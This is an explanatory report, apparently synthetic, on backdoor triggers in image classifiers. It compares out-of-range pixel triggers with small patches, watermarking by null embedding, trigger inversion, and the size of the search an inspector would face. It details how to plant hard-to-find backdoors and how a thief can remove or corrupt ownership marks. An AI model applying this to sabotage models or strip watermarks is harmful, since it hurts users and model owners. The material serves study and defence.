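# Backdoor triggers limited to out-of-range pixel values or small patches in image classifiers

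## Image inputs, backdoors and the two limits on triggers

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as a digit from 0 to 9, a type of road sign or a person's name. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label using numbers, called weights, that are set by training on labelled examples. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained or built into a classifier and that appears only when the image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on other images, but when the trigger is present it returns an answer the attacker chose in advance, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it.

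The planter can choose from many kinds of trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists patches and stickers, faint patterns blended over the picture, natural attributes such as glasses, and geometric warps. The planter can also restrict the trigger to pixel values that no real image can hold, or to a small patch. Either restriction might make the backdoor harder or easier for other people to reconstruct, copy or detect.

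### How an image reaches the network

An ordinary image file stores each pixel as one whole number in a grey picture or three (red, green and blue) in a colour picture. Each number has eight bits, so it can only range from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness).

Software usually changes these numbers twice before the network receives them. The first change is rescaling. PyTorch's *ToTensor*, a function in a widely used software library for neural networks, turns the integers from 0 to 255 into decimal numbers from 0 to 1, so that a mid-grey of 128 becomes about 0.502. (The library now recommends a two-step replacement with equivalent output.) The second change is normalisation, which centres the numbers and evens out their spread. PyTorch's *Normalize* does this separately for each colour:

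output = (input − mean) / standard deviation

An example in the PyTorch documentation normalizes the first channel, usually red, with a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229. This maps the brightest red, 1, to (1 − 0.485) / 0.229, or about 2.25, and the darkest, 0, to about −2.12.

The valid range is the set of pixel values that a real image can hold, which is 0 to 255 in a file and 0 to 1 after rescaling. Normalisation changes the range again, so a red value of 2, which is impossible just after rescaling, becomes ordinary, as do negative numbers. Anyone checking for out-of-range values therefore has to know which preprocessing stage the check applies to.

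None of these steps enforces the valid range. PyTorch's guide *Transforming and augmenting images* says the expected range follows implicitly from the type of number. Decimal images "are expected to have values in [0, 1]", but this is a convention. *ToTensor* rescales standard images and eight-bit arrays and returns everything else without scaling, so a value of 2000 in an array of decimals stays 2000. If that value is in the red channel, the normalisation formula then turns it into roughly 8,731.

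Mathematically, the network is a function that takes any list of real numbers of the right length. Its first layer multiplies the inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function, and these operations work on 8,731 as well as they do on 2.25. An out-of-range value is a number outside the valid range that the network can still process. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) describes an ownership mark that uses 2000 and −2000 on a scale where white is 1. An eight-bit file, where white is 255, would have to store 2000 as 510,000.

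Someone can therefore give the model an out-of-range pixel value only by passing it an array of numbers directly, not by uploading an ordinary photograph or holding a printed sticker in front of a camera.

### How a backdoor gets in, and how a trigger goes on

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the standard historical example, describes street-sign classifiers that read more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the signs carried a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each the size of a Post-it note. On clean signs, the yellow-square model averaged 89.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a model without a backdoor.

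The attacker takes a share of the training images, puts the trigger on them, changes their labels to the desired wrong answer, adds them to the training set and trains as usual. The network's structure stays as the customer specified it, so the weights have to encode how to recognise the trigger. In a classifier of handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that responded specifically to the trigger. A single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had checked is always dark in clean images, was enough to serve as the trigger. In attacks with this pixel that changed one chosen digit into another, the model failed to give the intended wrong answer on at most 0.09% of triggered images.

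Putting a trigger on an image is a small calculation. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, wrote it in a general form, which with p for the pattern reads:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·p

Here x is the original pixel, x' is the pixel after stamping, p is the trigger's value at that position, and m is the mask, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much of the original the trigger replaces. The pixel stays the same when m is 0 and takes the trigger's value when m is 1. In a colour image, the same mask value applies to all channels of a pixel.

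Take a grey image of 4 × 4 pixels on the 0 to 1 scale and stamp only its bottom right corner, a block of 2 × 2. The mask is 0 everywhere else, so the other twelve pixels do not change. The mask and pattern vary within the corner to show the different cases:

| Pixel in the corner | Original x | Mask m | Pattern p | Stamped x' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top right | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
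| Bottom left | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Bottom right | 0.8 | 1 | 2000 | 2000 |

The top left pixel turns white and the top right pixel keeps its value. The bottom left pixel is a mixture, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. The bottom right pixel gets an out-of-range value, because the formula doesn't restrict p to the valid range. Before *Neural Cleanse*, people who planted backdoors used only masks of 0 and 1. The values in between are useful mainly for finding an unknown trigger, since a search that works by small adjustments needs a mask that can change gradually.

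The usual measure of whether a backdoor works is the attack success rate, the share of triggered images that receive the planter's chosen label. If f is the model and t the chosen label, it is the probability that f(x') = t, where x' is the triggered version of an image x drawn at random from a test set. The calculation is the same when the planter is not attacking anyone, though the name is then awkward. A low score can mislead because some test images already belong to the chosen class. With ten equally common classes, an accurate model with no backdoor will score about 10%.

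Researchers also report clean accuracy, the share of untriggered images that the model labels correctly. A customer who checks only this average can miss a drop in one class. In the street-sign experiment, the average barely changed, but clean accuracy on speed-limit signs, the class the backdoor was meant to produce, fell from 88.3% to 82.9% in the model backdoored with the yellow square and to 76.3% in the one backdoored with the bomb.

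### An attacker and a user, or an owner and a thief

People plant backdoors for two different reasons. In *BadNets*, an attacker plants the backdoor. A user pays an outside firm to train a model, or downloads a finished one, then tests it on held-back images and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. A backdoored model passes this test because the held-back images contain no triggers. This exposure is common. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used weights from third parties.

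In the other setting, the model's rightful owner plants the backdoor. Training a model is expensive and copying it costs nothing, so a customer may pass it on or resell it. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, proposed using a backdoor as a watermark that lets the owner later prove a model is theirs. The owner trains the model to give particular wrong labels to a secret set of images. If a suspect model gives the same wrong labels, it is very probably a copy. The owner can test this by sending it the images, without access to its weights. Other schemes, including Li and colleagues', use a pattern that the owner can stamp on any image instead of a set of whole images.

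Adi and colleagues also set out requirements for such a mark. It should not affect the model's ordinary accuracy. A thief who knows the method should be unable to remove the mark, and someone without the secret should be unable to use the mark to claim the model. They treat ownership piracy, in which a thief adds a second mark to an already marked model, as a separate problem.

Both settings have the same two roles. The planter, who may be an attacker or the model's owner, puts the backdoor in. The inspector, who may be a worried user or a thief who wants to remove the owner's mark, tries to find it. "Defence" can therefore mean either an owner protecting a planted mark or a user restricting the model's inputs to keep triggers out.

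A limit on triggers can help one party and harm another. If a limit made triggers impossible to reconstruct from the model, it would help an owner who had watermarked the model with a backdoor, because a thief could not find the watermark and train it away. It would also harm a user with a sabotaged model, who could not find and remove the backdoor either. Similarly, a service that accepts only ordinary image files blocks every trigger made of out-of-range values. This makes a user who runs the service safer. But if a thief runs the service with a stolen model, the owner cannot submit such a trigger to prove the theft and needs another way to get access to the model, perhaps through a court.

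### The two limits and the three questions

The two limits apply to different symbols in the stamping formula. Limiting triggers to out-of-range values constrains the pattern p, whose values must lie outside the valid range wherever the trigger covers the image. Limiting triggers to small patches constrains the mask m, which must be 0 except in a compact block covering a few per cent of the image. The four-pixel block in the table is too large to qualify because it covers a quarter of its image, but it would cover only about 0.5% of a 28 × 28 digit.

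A planter can adopt either limit, both, or neither. The yellow square in *BadNets* is small and has an ordinary colour. Li and colleagues' pattern is small and out of range. Dunnett and colleagues describe a trigger that satisfies neither limit, in which the planter blends a faint picture of Hello Kitty over the entire image. An experiment on a small patch of extreme values tests both limits at once, so it cannot by itself show which of them produced the result.

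An inspector might want to invert the trigger, that is, to reconstruct it from the model. To do this, the inspector takes some clean images and searches for a mask and a pattern that make the model give many of those images the same label. The search may recover the planter's actual pattern or find a different one with the same effect, which is good enough for some purposes. However, finding a pattern that works does not prove that anybody planted it. As Gu and colleagues point out, earlier researchers had found single alterations that fool models without backdoors on many different images.

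Copying starts with one or more triggered images, from which the inspector tries to make new ones that also work. This looks easy with a plain stamped patch, because the inspector can cut it out of one picture and paste it into another. Some attackers prevent this by giving every image its own trigger, which fails on any other image. Such a trigger can still be a modest local pattern, so size alone does not determine whether a trigger can be copied. Copying also differs from ownership piracy, in which the thief doesn't use the existing trigger but trains a new one into the model.

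Detection is really two tasks, and confusing them causes a good deal of trouble. Detecting a backdoored model means deciding whether a given model contains a backdoor, usually before anyone relies on it and without a single triggered image to look at. Detecting a triggered image means deciding whether one particular input carries a trigger, at the moment it arrives. (A third task, searching the training data for doctored examples, is open only to people who have that data. An inspector in either setting typically has the finished model and a modest collection of clean images.)

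Detecting a triggered image can be much easier than detecting a backdoored model. If an out-of-range trigger puts the value 2000 in an image, checking whether each rescaled pixel lies between 0 and 1 is enough to spot it. But that check can't reveal a model's backdoor before a triggered image arrives. Conversely, an inspector might correctly conclude that a model has a backdoor and still be unable to tell which incoming images will activate it. For both tasks, the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate, because a test that flagged every model or every image would be useless even though it missed nothing.

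## The case for out-of-range values

The best-developed argument for out-of-range triggers comes from people who want to mark models they own. Such a mark has to survive attempts to remove it by a thief who has the weights and some training images. In their survey *Deep Learning Backdoors*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) say the largest hurdle for ownership marks is that neural networks are built to be tuned and trained incrementally. A little further training can often remove a backdoor that was put in by training.

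Li, Wenger, Shan, Zhao and Zheng proposed extreme pixel values as a way round this. The first edition of their paper is Li, Willson and colleagues (2019), *Persistent and Unforgeable Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*. Later editions, titled *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, test more tasks and retreat from at least one claim, so it matters which edition a figure comes from.

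### A square of 2000s

The trigger is a 6 × 6 pixel square. Each pixel in it is either +λ or −λ, with λ set to 2000, whereas ordinary pixels range from 0 to 1. In the stamping formula, the mask is 1 inside the square and 0 outside, and p is +λ or −λ. Li and colleagues report that values of λ above 1000 had the properties they wanted in all their models, and they used 2000 throughout for consistency.

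The signs of the square's pixel values form a 36-bit code, with +2000 for a 1 and −2000 for a 0, which allows 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, different squares. The owner computes the code, the square's position and its label from a digital signature. In one digit model, the square sat against the right-hand edge of the image and the label was 7. The square covers 4.6% of a 28 × 28 digit image and 1.6% of a 48 × 48 road sign image.

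### Null embedding and true embedding

The owner null-embeds a pattern by stamping it on training images from every class and keeping their correct labels, so a stop sign with the pattern on it is still labeled a stop sign. After enough of these examples, the model ignores the pattern. The owner true-embeds a pattern by stamping it on images from every class and giving them all the same label, as in an ordinary backdoor.

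One pattern can't do both jobs, because the training labels would contradict each other. The owner therefore null-embeds the pattern and true-embeds its inverse, which has the same size and position but swaps every +2000 for −2000 and every −2000 for +2000. The combination is called dual embedding. (The 2019 edition true-embeds the pattern and null-embeds the inverse, which comes to the same thing.)

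The owner trains the network from scratch on clean and stamped images together. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = ℓ(x, y) + α·ℓ(x_true, t) + β·ℓ(x_null, y)

Here x is a clean image and y is its correct label. The stamped copies are x_null, which carries the null-embedded pattern, and x_true, which carries the inverse. The owner's chosen label is t, and α and β weight the stamped copies. The cross-entropy loss ℓ is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label it is supposed to produce. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

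Suppose a half-trained model gives "stop sign" a probability of 90% on a clean stop sign and 50% on the null-stamped copy, and gives the owner's label only 10% on the inverse-stamped copy. The three losses are about 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. With α and β both at 0.5, the total is about 1.6. More than two thirds of that comes from the true embedding, so the next adjustments will mostly strengthen it.

Null embedding trains a model to ignore a pattern of extreme pixel values, and it is the half of the mark that gives stronger evidence of ownership. Li and colleagues found that a model gives the same label to every image carrying a given extreme pattern, even if nobody trained it to, because values such as 2000 outweigh the rest of the image. Almost any extreme pattern is therefore a natural trigger, meaning one that works although nobody planted it. If a suspect digit classifier labels every image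 with the owner's square as 7, that proves little, because an unmarked classifier had about one chance in ten of doing the same. An unmarked classifier is much less likely to keep reading digits correctly with 2000s stamped over them.

To verify a mark, a judge measures how often the model gives the owner's label on true-stamped images and how often the null pattern leaves its answer unchanged. The lower of the two rates must reach a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 80%. In the 2019 edition, unmarked digit models scored 9.97% and 10.07% on these tests, and unmarked road-sign models scored 2.59% and 3.05%. These rates are close to chance, and no unmarked model passed.

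### What the mark costs in accuracy

For the 2019 version, Li and colleagues trained one unmarked and one marked model on each of three tasks: recognizing handwritten digits, German road signs, and the faces of 1,283 people from YouTube videos.

| Task | Clean accuracy, unmarked | Clean accuracy, marked | True embedding recognised | Null embedding recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.24% | 98.63% | 100% | 99.59% |
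| Road signs | 97.10% | 94.90% | 100% | 99.48% |
| Faces | 98.60% | 98.74% | 100% | 99.48% |

The error rate rose from 0.76% to 1.37% on digits and from 2.90% to 5.10% on road signs, while the face model got slightly better. They call the effect on accuracy negligible, but the two increases look larger relative to the original error rates. With only one pair of models per task, some of this could be ordinary variation between training runs.

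The latest version covers six tasks, four of them on images, with ten models for each. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, recognition of the mark stayed high, but clean accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.6%. That loss matters to an owner selling accuracy, though it is far from crippling. On WISDM, one of the tasks without images, marked models gave the owner's label on every true-stamped input. Their accuracy on null-stamped inputs was 87.2%, close to the 87.7% they scored on clean ones.

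Marking a model might also make it less accurate after a customer adapts it to a new job. Li and colleagues retrained their German road-sign models to read American signs. When they retrained every layer, the unmarked model reached 92.06% accuracy and the marked one reached 91.18%, a difference of three images in a test set of 340. When they retrained only the last layers, the marked model did better, by 13.5 points in one case. They don't explain why, and there is nothing in the design that would lead one to expect it.

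### Cheaper patterns

A solid square can cover a whole feature of the object underneath, such as an animal's head. In *Extending Null Embedding for Deep Neural Network (DNN) Watermarking* (2025), Altınay, İşler and Erkin tried to reduce this loss by rearranging the pixels. The paper grew out of Altınay's 2024 bachelor's thesis of the same title, which explains the choice of each pattern. Pixels along the top and left edges rarely show the object. A circle has the shortest outline for its area, which might matter because networks learn from neighbouring pixels. A triangle has a diagonal side, and Altınay expected few important features to follow a diagonal. The fourth pattern scatters its pixels at random over the image so that no feature disappears completely.

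Each pattern uses 36 pixels or close to it. (The triangle has rows of one to eight pixels, which add up to exactly 36.) Altınay and colleagues also dropped the true embedding, which they considered unnecessary, and kept only the null embedding. They stamped a tenth of the training images, added the copies to the training set, and trained each kind of model five times. These are their averages on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations:

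| Pattern | Clean accuracy | Correct labels on stamped images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.91 ± 0.19% | 12.14 ± 1.26% |
| Square | 82.44 ± 0.39% | 96.67 ± 1.78% |
| Random pixels | 82.61 ± 0.20% | 66.48 ± 5.30% |
| Top and left edges | 82.60 ± 0.30% | 99.50 ± 0.18% |
| Circle | 83.01 ± 0.27% | 95.50 ± 1.17% |
| Triangle | 82.79 ± 0.17% | 99.44 ± 0.25% |

Altınay and colleagues prefer the triangle, which lowers accuracy by 0.12 points, compared with 0.47 for the square. That difference is about as large as the variation between runs of the square, and each average comes from only five runs. They also selected each run's best point in training using the same images they used for the comparison, which makes every result look slightly better. The results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the triangle reduces accuracy less than the square.

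The random pattern did clearly worse on recognition than the square. It has as many extreme pixels, but the model learned to ignore them only about two thirds of the time. A compact block therefore seems to help the model learn the null embedding, at least on photographs.

No pattern measurably reduced accuracy on handwritten digits, where every model, marked or not, scored between 99.38% and 99.44%. Li and colleagues had used a stamping rate of 50% for digits in their later experiments, but Altınay and colleagues found no benefit in going above 10%. Some of the earlier accuracy loss on digits may therefore have come from a higher stamping rate than the mark needed.

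An unmarked digit model correctly labeled 95.15% of the stamped images, with a standard deviation of 4.37 points. Altınay and colleagues suggest a pass mark of 99%, which is less than one standard deviation higher, so an unmarked model could plausibly pass. Without the true embedding, no other test would catch the mistake. Their statement that null embedding alone gives almost no false positives is reasonable for CIFAR-10 but not for digits.

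This also conflicts with the 2019 result, in which unmarked digit models did no better than chance on stamped images. Scale may be part of the explanation. Altınay and colleagues describe ±2000 as far outside a normal range of 0 to 255, and on that scale 2000 is only about eight times as bright as white. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it is 2,000 times as bright. The same values would disturb a network much less if it received unscaled pixels. But scale can't fully explain the conflict, since the same values overwhelmed the unmarked CIFAR-10 models.

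Altınay and colleagues left retraining attacks for future work, so it is unknown whether the less demanding patterns are as hard to remove as the square. Owners would use extreme values mainly to make the trigger hard to remove.

### Why a thief is supposed to fail

In a talk on 30 October 2019, Li and colleagues explained why retraining could not change the model's response to an out-of-range trigger. An ordinary picture produces graded probabilities, such as 0.901 for the top label and a few hundredths for others. An out-of-range input saturates the output, so one label gets exactly 1 and the rest get exactly 0.

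Suppose a thief now tries to retrain the model so that the stamped image gets a different label. The loss contains the logarithm of the probability the model currently gives to that label. The probability is 0, and log(0) is undefined. Training works by computing the gradient, the list of slopes that shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Without a defined loss there is no gradient, and without a gradient the weights stay where they are. (The 2019 paper calls log(0) an irrational number. It isn't a number at all, since the logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches 0.)

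The 2019 edition extends the argument from removing the mark to finding it. Its third theorem states that a thief looking for the pattern and its label can't use any method based on a loss or a gradient and has to guess. For the digit model there are 529 possible positions for the square, 10 labels and 2³⁶ codes, so a single guess succeeds with probability 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁵. Trying every combination at one guess per second would take about 11.5 million years.

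If this is right, extreme values would protect a saboteur's backdoor just as well as an owner's mark.

Another argument for concealment doesn't depend on saturation blocking the gradient. Almost every extreme pattern sends all images to one label, so finding a pattern that does this doesn't help an inspector identify the one the owner planted. The null-embedded pattern is the unusual one, and the inspector would have to find it among all the codes and positions.

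Li and colleagues describe an optional step, called null hiding, that hides even that. After the main training, the owner briefly trains the model to treat the null pattern as an ordinary trigger. Someone who knows the pattern can later restore the null embedding with a little more training. An inspector would then have to retrain the model for each candidate pattern instead of just running it. The drawback is that a judge also has to retrain the suspect model, which requires a copy of its weights.

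### Testing the saturation argument with numbers

The following example is this report's own derivation, not a published result. A model has two labels, A and B. One pixel has a weight of 0.1 towards A and 0 towards B, and the rest of the image contributes nothing. The pixel adds 0.1 to A's score if it is white, with a value of 1, and 200 if its value is 2000.

The network turns scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 0.1 and 0 give A 52.5% and B 47.5%. Scores of 200 and 0 give B a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds B's probability to exactly 0. In 64-bit arithmetic, one such pixel would not be enough, but 36 of them shifting the scores in the same direction would. This part of Li and colleagues'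 explanation is correct.

Now a thief wants the model to answer B. What happens next depends on how the software calculates the loss:

| Method | Loss | Slopes for the scores of A and B | Effect of a training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the logarithm of the rounded probability | Infinite or undefined | Undefined | Invalid numbers spread through the weights |
| First raise any probability below 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷ | 16.1 | 0 and 0 | None |
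| Compute the loss directly from the scores | 200 | +1 and −1 | A large change towards B |

The last method never forms the tiny probability. It uses an equivalent expression for the loss, in which s_A and s_B are the two scores:

loss = log(e^s_A + e^s_B) − s_B

To keep e²⁰⁰ from overflowing, the software factors out the larger score and computes 200 + log(1 + e⁻²⁰⁰) − 0. The middle term rounds to zero, which is harmless here, and the loss is 200, which is large but finite. Its slopes are +1 for A's score and −1 for B's, so lowering A's score or raising B's would reduce the loss.

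The gradient for each weight is the gradient for its score multiplied by the pixel value. The gradients for the two weights are therefore +2,000 and −2,000, which is 2,000 times the most that a white pixel could produce. With the step size of 0.001 that Li and colleagues used for digits, one step on this image changes A's weight from 0.1 to −1.9 and B's from 0 to 2. The model now classifies the stamped image as B by a margin of 7,800. The same step also damages the model, because an ordinary image with a white pixel in that place now scores 3.9 higher for B than for A, enough to make the model 98% sure that the image is B.

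A more patient thief would use a smaller step size. At 0.0000001, each step narrows the gap between A and B by 0.8, so closing it takes 250 steps. The stamped image is then on the point of changing label, and both weights are at 0.05. On an ordinary image with a white pixel, the relative score has moved by only 0.1, so the model's normal behaviour has hardly changed.

The same point applies to a search for the trigger, which changes the pixels instead of the weights. When the software computes the loss from the scores, the gradient with respect to the pixel is 0.1 times A's probability. It is about 0.05 at a pixel value of 1 and almost exactly 0.1 at 2000, so it doesn't disappear at the extreme value. Whether a practical search gets from the valid range to 2000 depends on where it starts and which values it allows.

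Real networks are more complicated than this example. Li and colleagues' networks use units that output 0 for any negative input, and a unit that extreme pixels push far below 0 passes no gradient back. This saturation happens inside the network, so it can block training no matter how the software computes the loss. The number of units that saturate depends on the pattern and the weights, so the severity of the problem may vary from trivial to serious between models.

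Still, the loss is probably not always undefined. In Altınay and colleagues' experiments, unmarked CIFAR-10 models had an average loss of 73.61 on stamped images. That corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻³² for the correct label, so the extreme pixels made the models almost certain that the correct label was wrong. But the loss was finite, and well above the maximum of 16.1 that a probability floor of 10⁻⁷ would have imposed.

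The embedding process supports the same conclusion. The owner embeds the mark by ordinary training on images full of pixels set to 2000. If extreme pixels always made the loss undefined, this training should fail too, unless a new network with random weights somehow avoided saturating. Yet Li and colleagues' marked models learned both embeddings almost perfectly.

The reported results of a thief's attempts also differ, and the table could explain why. In the 2019 edition, someone who tried to add a new mark made no progress and left the existing model almost unchanged, as one would expect from slopes of 0. Altınay and colleagues, describing the 2020 edition, say that such an attempt disables the model, which is closer to what enormous slopes would do. The latest edition also says that a thief who knows the pattern can corrupt the mark with a little training, although the 2019 edition said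 that the mark's true-embedded half could not be changed.

The obstacle to gradient methods therefore depends partly on how the inspector's software is implemented. This makes it weak protection, because whoever plants the backdoor doesn't choose that software, and a thief who gets an undefined loss can rewrite a line of code to avoid it.

Null embedding may be hard to add for a different reason. Li and colleagues suggest that it changes which parts of the image the model uses, and that changing this later disrupts everything the model has learned. This is plausible because, to keep a pixel at 2000 from moving a score by more than 0.1, its overall weight has to be at most 0.00005, which makes the pixel useless at ordinary values too. The networks in these experiments also apply the same first-layer weights all over the image, so they can't set the weights to zero only under the square. Later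 layers have to cancel the effect, and it makes sense that this would be easier to learn from the start.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues started a new null embedding at a pixel value of 1 and raised it by 1 at a time to 2000, to avoid exposing the model to a sudden extreme. The embedding worked at first but was lost as the values grew. The test used the digit model and a small training set, but it suggests that a null embedding is hard to add late even when saturation comes on gradually.

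### What Li and colleagues did not test

The owner has to embed the mark when first training the model, so they can't protect an existing model and must retrain from scratch to change the mark. This could rule the scheme out for a model that took weeks to train, though Li and colleagues list it as a practical inconvenience.

Their networks were also small, with four trainable layers in the digit classifier and eight in the road-sign classifier. They did not test the scheme on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, because they lacked the data and computing power to train such models from scratch. They expected ImageNet's larger pictures to allow a square of 24 × 24 pixels, but did not measure how much a mark of that size would reduce accuracy.

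## The case for small patches

The square in Li and colleagues' scheme is small and has out-of-range pixel values, but part of their argument for it applies equally to a small patch of ordinary black and white pixels. Such a patch changes very little of the image, and it can be printed as a real sticker, which is impossible with a pixel value of 2000. The model's normal accuracy stays almost intact, so an accuracy test reveals little, and an inspector who doesn't know the pattern would have to search an enormous number of possible ones.

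### How little a patch has to change

In *TROJANZOO*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a shared platform to test eight ways of planting a backdoor. For each setting, they trained ten models and tested each on 100 triggered images. They then shrank the trigger on CIFAR-10 to a single opaque pixel out of the 1,024 in each image. Of the seven methods that could use a trigger this small, five had attack success rates above 95%, and the other two reached 90.0% and 77.7%.

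The simplest method, a plain stamped patch, succeeded 95.1% of the time with one pixel and 94.5% with an opaque 3 × 3 block, so shrinking the patch did not lower its success rate. The one-pixel models could lose up to 5 points of clean accuracy, a looser limit than the 3 points in the main size comparison. On larger photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, where a 3 × 3 block covers about 0.02% of the image, the plain patch succeeded 90.0% of the time.

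Visibility mattered more than size, so a patch can be tiny, but its pixels usually have to stand out. When Pang and colleagues made the trigger on these photographs 80% transparent and enlarged it to 7 × 7 pixels, the success rates of six of seven attack methods fell to between 11% and 12%, about the rate for a model with no backdoor.

In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) measured how backdoor training affects accuracy on clean images. They retrained four well-known networks on three image collections, with a trigger on 0.5% to 2% of the training images. Average clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in almost every case. The largest drop was from 83.96% to 81.90%, on a collection of photographs in 200 classes. An inspector who doesn't know what a clean model would have scored is unlikely to notice a two-point drop.

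### Counting the patterns

In their 2019 talk, Li and colleagues worked out the odds of guessing their square. The number of candidates is

(height − n + 1) × (width − n + 1) × Y × 2^(n²)

where n is the side of the block in pixels and Y is the number of labels. For the 6 × 6 square on a 28 × 28 digit, which can start in any of 23 rows and 23 columns, this gives the 529 × 10 × 2³⁶ combinations already described, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁴. It doesn't matter which two values the pixels can take, so a black-and-white block has exactly as many candidates as one made of 2000s and −2000s.

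The talk assumes one check a second, which was reasonable. In their later paper, Li and colleagues measured 0.45 seconds for a check on 1,000 digits and 1.8 seconds for one on all 10,000 test digits. (The later paper's rule for placing the square allows only 484 positions, which shortens the full search by less than a tenth.) However, the times printed in the talk don't follow from its own probabilities:

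| Task | Chance that one guess is right | Time to try every candidate | Time printed in the talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 11.5 million years | 69.2 million years |
| Road signs | 1.83 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 173 million years | 242 million years |
| Faces | 5.40 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5.9 billion years | 275 million years |

The printed time is six times too long for digits and about 21 times too short for faces, so no single error explains the differences. The probabilities are correct, and any of these times would be long enough to discourage a thief.

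Someone guessing the trigger could search much faster than the table suggests. They wouldn't need to guess the label, because stamping a pattern on a few images shows which label it produces. They also wouldn't need to test each pattern on 1,000 images, since ten would be enough to rule out nearly all the wrong ones. At the measured speed of 10,000 images in 1.8 seconds, checking every position and code on ten images would take about 2,000 years on one graphics card, far less than 11.5 million years. A thousand cards would take two years, though few people would use that much computing to attack a digit classifier.

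The count also depends heavily on the size of the patch, and it favours larger ones. For a black-and-white block on a 28 × 28 digit with ten labels, the same formula gives:

| Block | Candidates | Time at one check a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 15,680 | 4.4 hours |
| 2 × 2 | 116,640 | 32 hours |
| 3 × 3 | 3.5 million | 40 days |
| 4 × 4 | 410 million | 13 years |
| 5 × 5 | 193 billion | 6,100 years |
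| 6 × 6 | 364 trillion | 11.5 million years |

A planter who uses the one-pixel result therefore gives up nearly all the protection that comes from having many possible triggers. Using more shades would restore some of it. A single grey pixel with 256 possible levels has about two million candidates, which would take 23 days to search. But this helps only if the model responds to one shade and not to similar ones.

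### Guessing and searching

The count assumes that the inspector learns nothing from a wrong guess except that it was wrong, and that only an exact match will work.

A simplified model shows how much the first assumption matters. Suppose the inspector knows the position and the label, and each of the 36 pixels adds one point to the label's score when it has the right value. An inspector who can't see the score has up to 2³⁶ codes to try, which would take about 2,200 years at one a second. An inspector who can see the score starts with any code and flips one pixel at a time, keeping each flip that raises the score and undoing each one that lowers it. Finding the whole code this way takes 37 seconds, one for the starting code and one for each flip.

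An inspector who has the weights can do this faster still, because one gradient calculation shows how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel. In a real network the pixels' effects on the score interact, so a search has to take many small steps and may stop at a pattern that is only fairly good. Its running time still depends on the number of steps and labels, not on the number of possible patterns. Pang and colleagues measured about half an hour for Neural Cleanse, a search that treats an unusually small pattern as a sign of a backdoor. A fast search can still fail, but how often it fails can't be inferred from the number of possible patterns.

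Li and colleagues ruled out such a search because, they argued, extreme values leave no usable gradient. Even if that is true of extreme values, the argument doesn't apply to a black-and-white patch, whose values are ordinary. The count therefore protects a small patch on its own much less than it seems to.

The assumption that a trigger must match exactly is also weak. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted a 3 × 3 trigger in a CIFAR-10 classifier and ran a gradient search repeatedly from random starting points. The searches recovered a continuous set of different triggers, many with a higher attack success rate than the original. A model trained on a checkerboard trigger also responded to the checkerboard with its colours swapped, and to some patterns in between. Qiao and colleagues agreed that testing every possible pattern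 would be impractical, since a 3 × 3 colour block has 27 numbers to set, but their searches found working triggers without doing so.

Near-copies help a guesser more when more of them work. Suppose, for illustration, that a model responds to any version of the 6 × 6 block with at most six wrong pixels. About 2.4 million codes would then work at the right position. One guess in 152 million would succeed, so a guesser making one guess a second would need about five years on average.

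One premise of the count holds up well, that the planter can choose almost any pattern. A 3 × 3 block has 512 possible black-and-white patterns, or 51 if rotations, reflections and colour inversions of the same pattern count as one. Qiao and colleagues planted a backdoor with each of the 51, and the attack success rates ranged from 92.3% to 99.8%, averaging 98.7%. An inspector therefore can't shorten the list much by ruling out patterns that don't work.

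Not every near-copy of a trigger works, however. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), Li, Zhai and colleagues (a different group from the designers of the ownership mark) trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3 × 3 black and grey square always in the same corner. Moving the square by 2 or 3 pixels cut its attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Brightening the grey pixels made little difference, but darkening them reduced the rate sharply. Qiao and colleagues had put their triggers at random positions during training, so someone inspecting those models wouldn't have to guess the position.

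### Size, position and colour

Abad and colleagues ran the broadest of the older studies of what makes a patch work. Their square patches had sides of 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width, so even the largest covered only 0.64% of the image. They placed each patch in a corner or in the middle and coloured it black, white or green. They repeated every combination five times and also tested two kinds of trigger that aren't patches, for a total of 11,120 backdoored models by their count. (The settings they describe add up to 9,920, because the digit images had no green patches.)

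Whether the backdoor worked often depended on the size of the patch. On CIFAR-10, enlarging a black corner patch from 6% to 8% of the image width raised one network's attack success rate from 40% to more than 90%. On digit images, another network's rate stayed near 10% with the two smaller of three patch sizes but reached as much as 80% with the largest.

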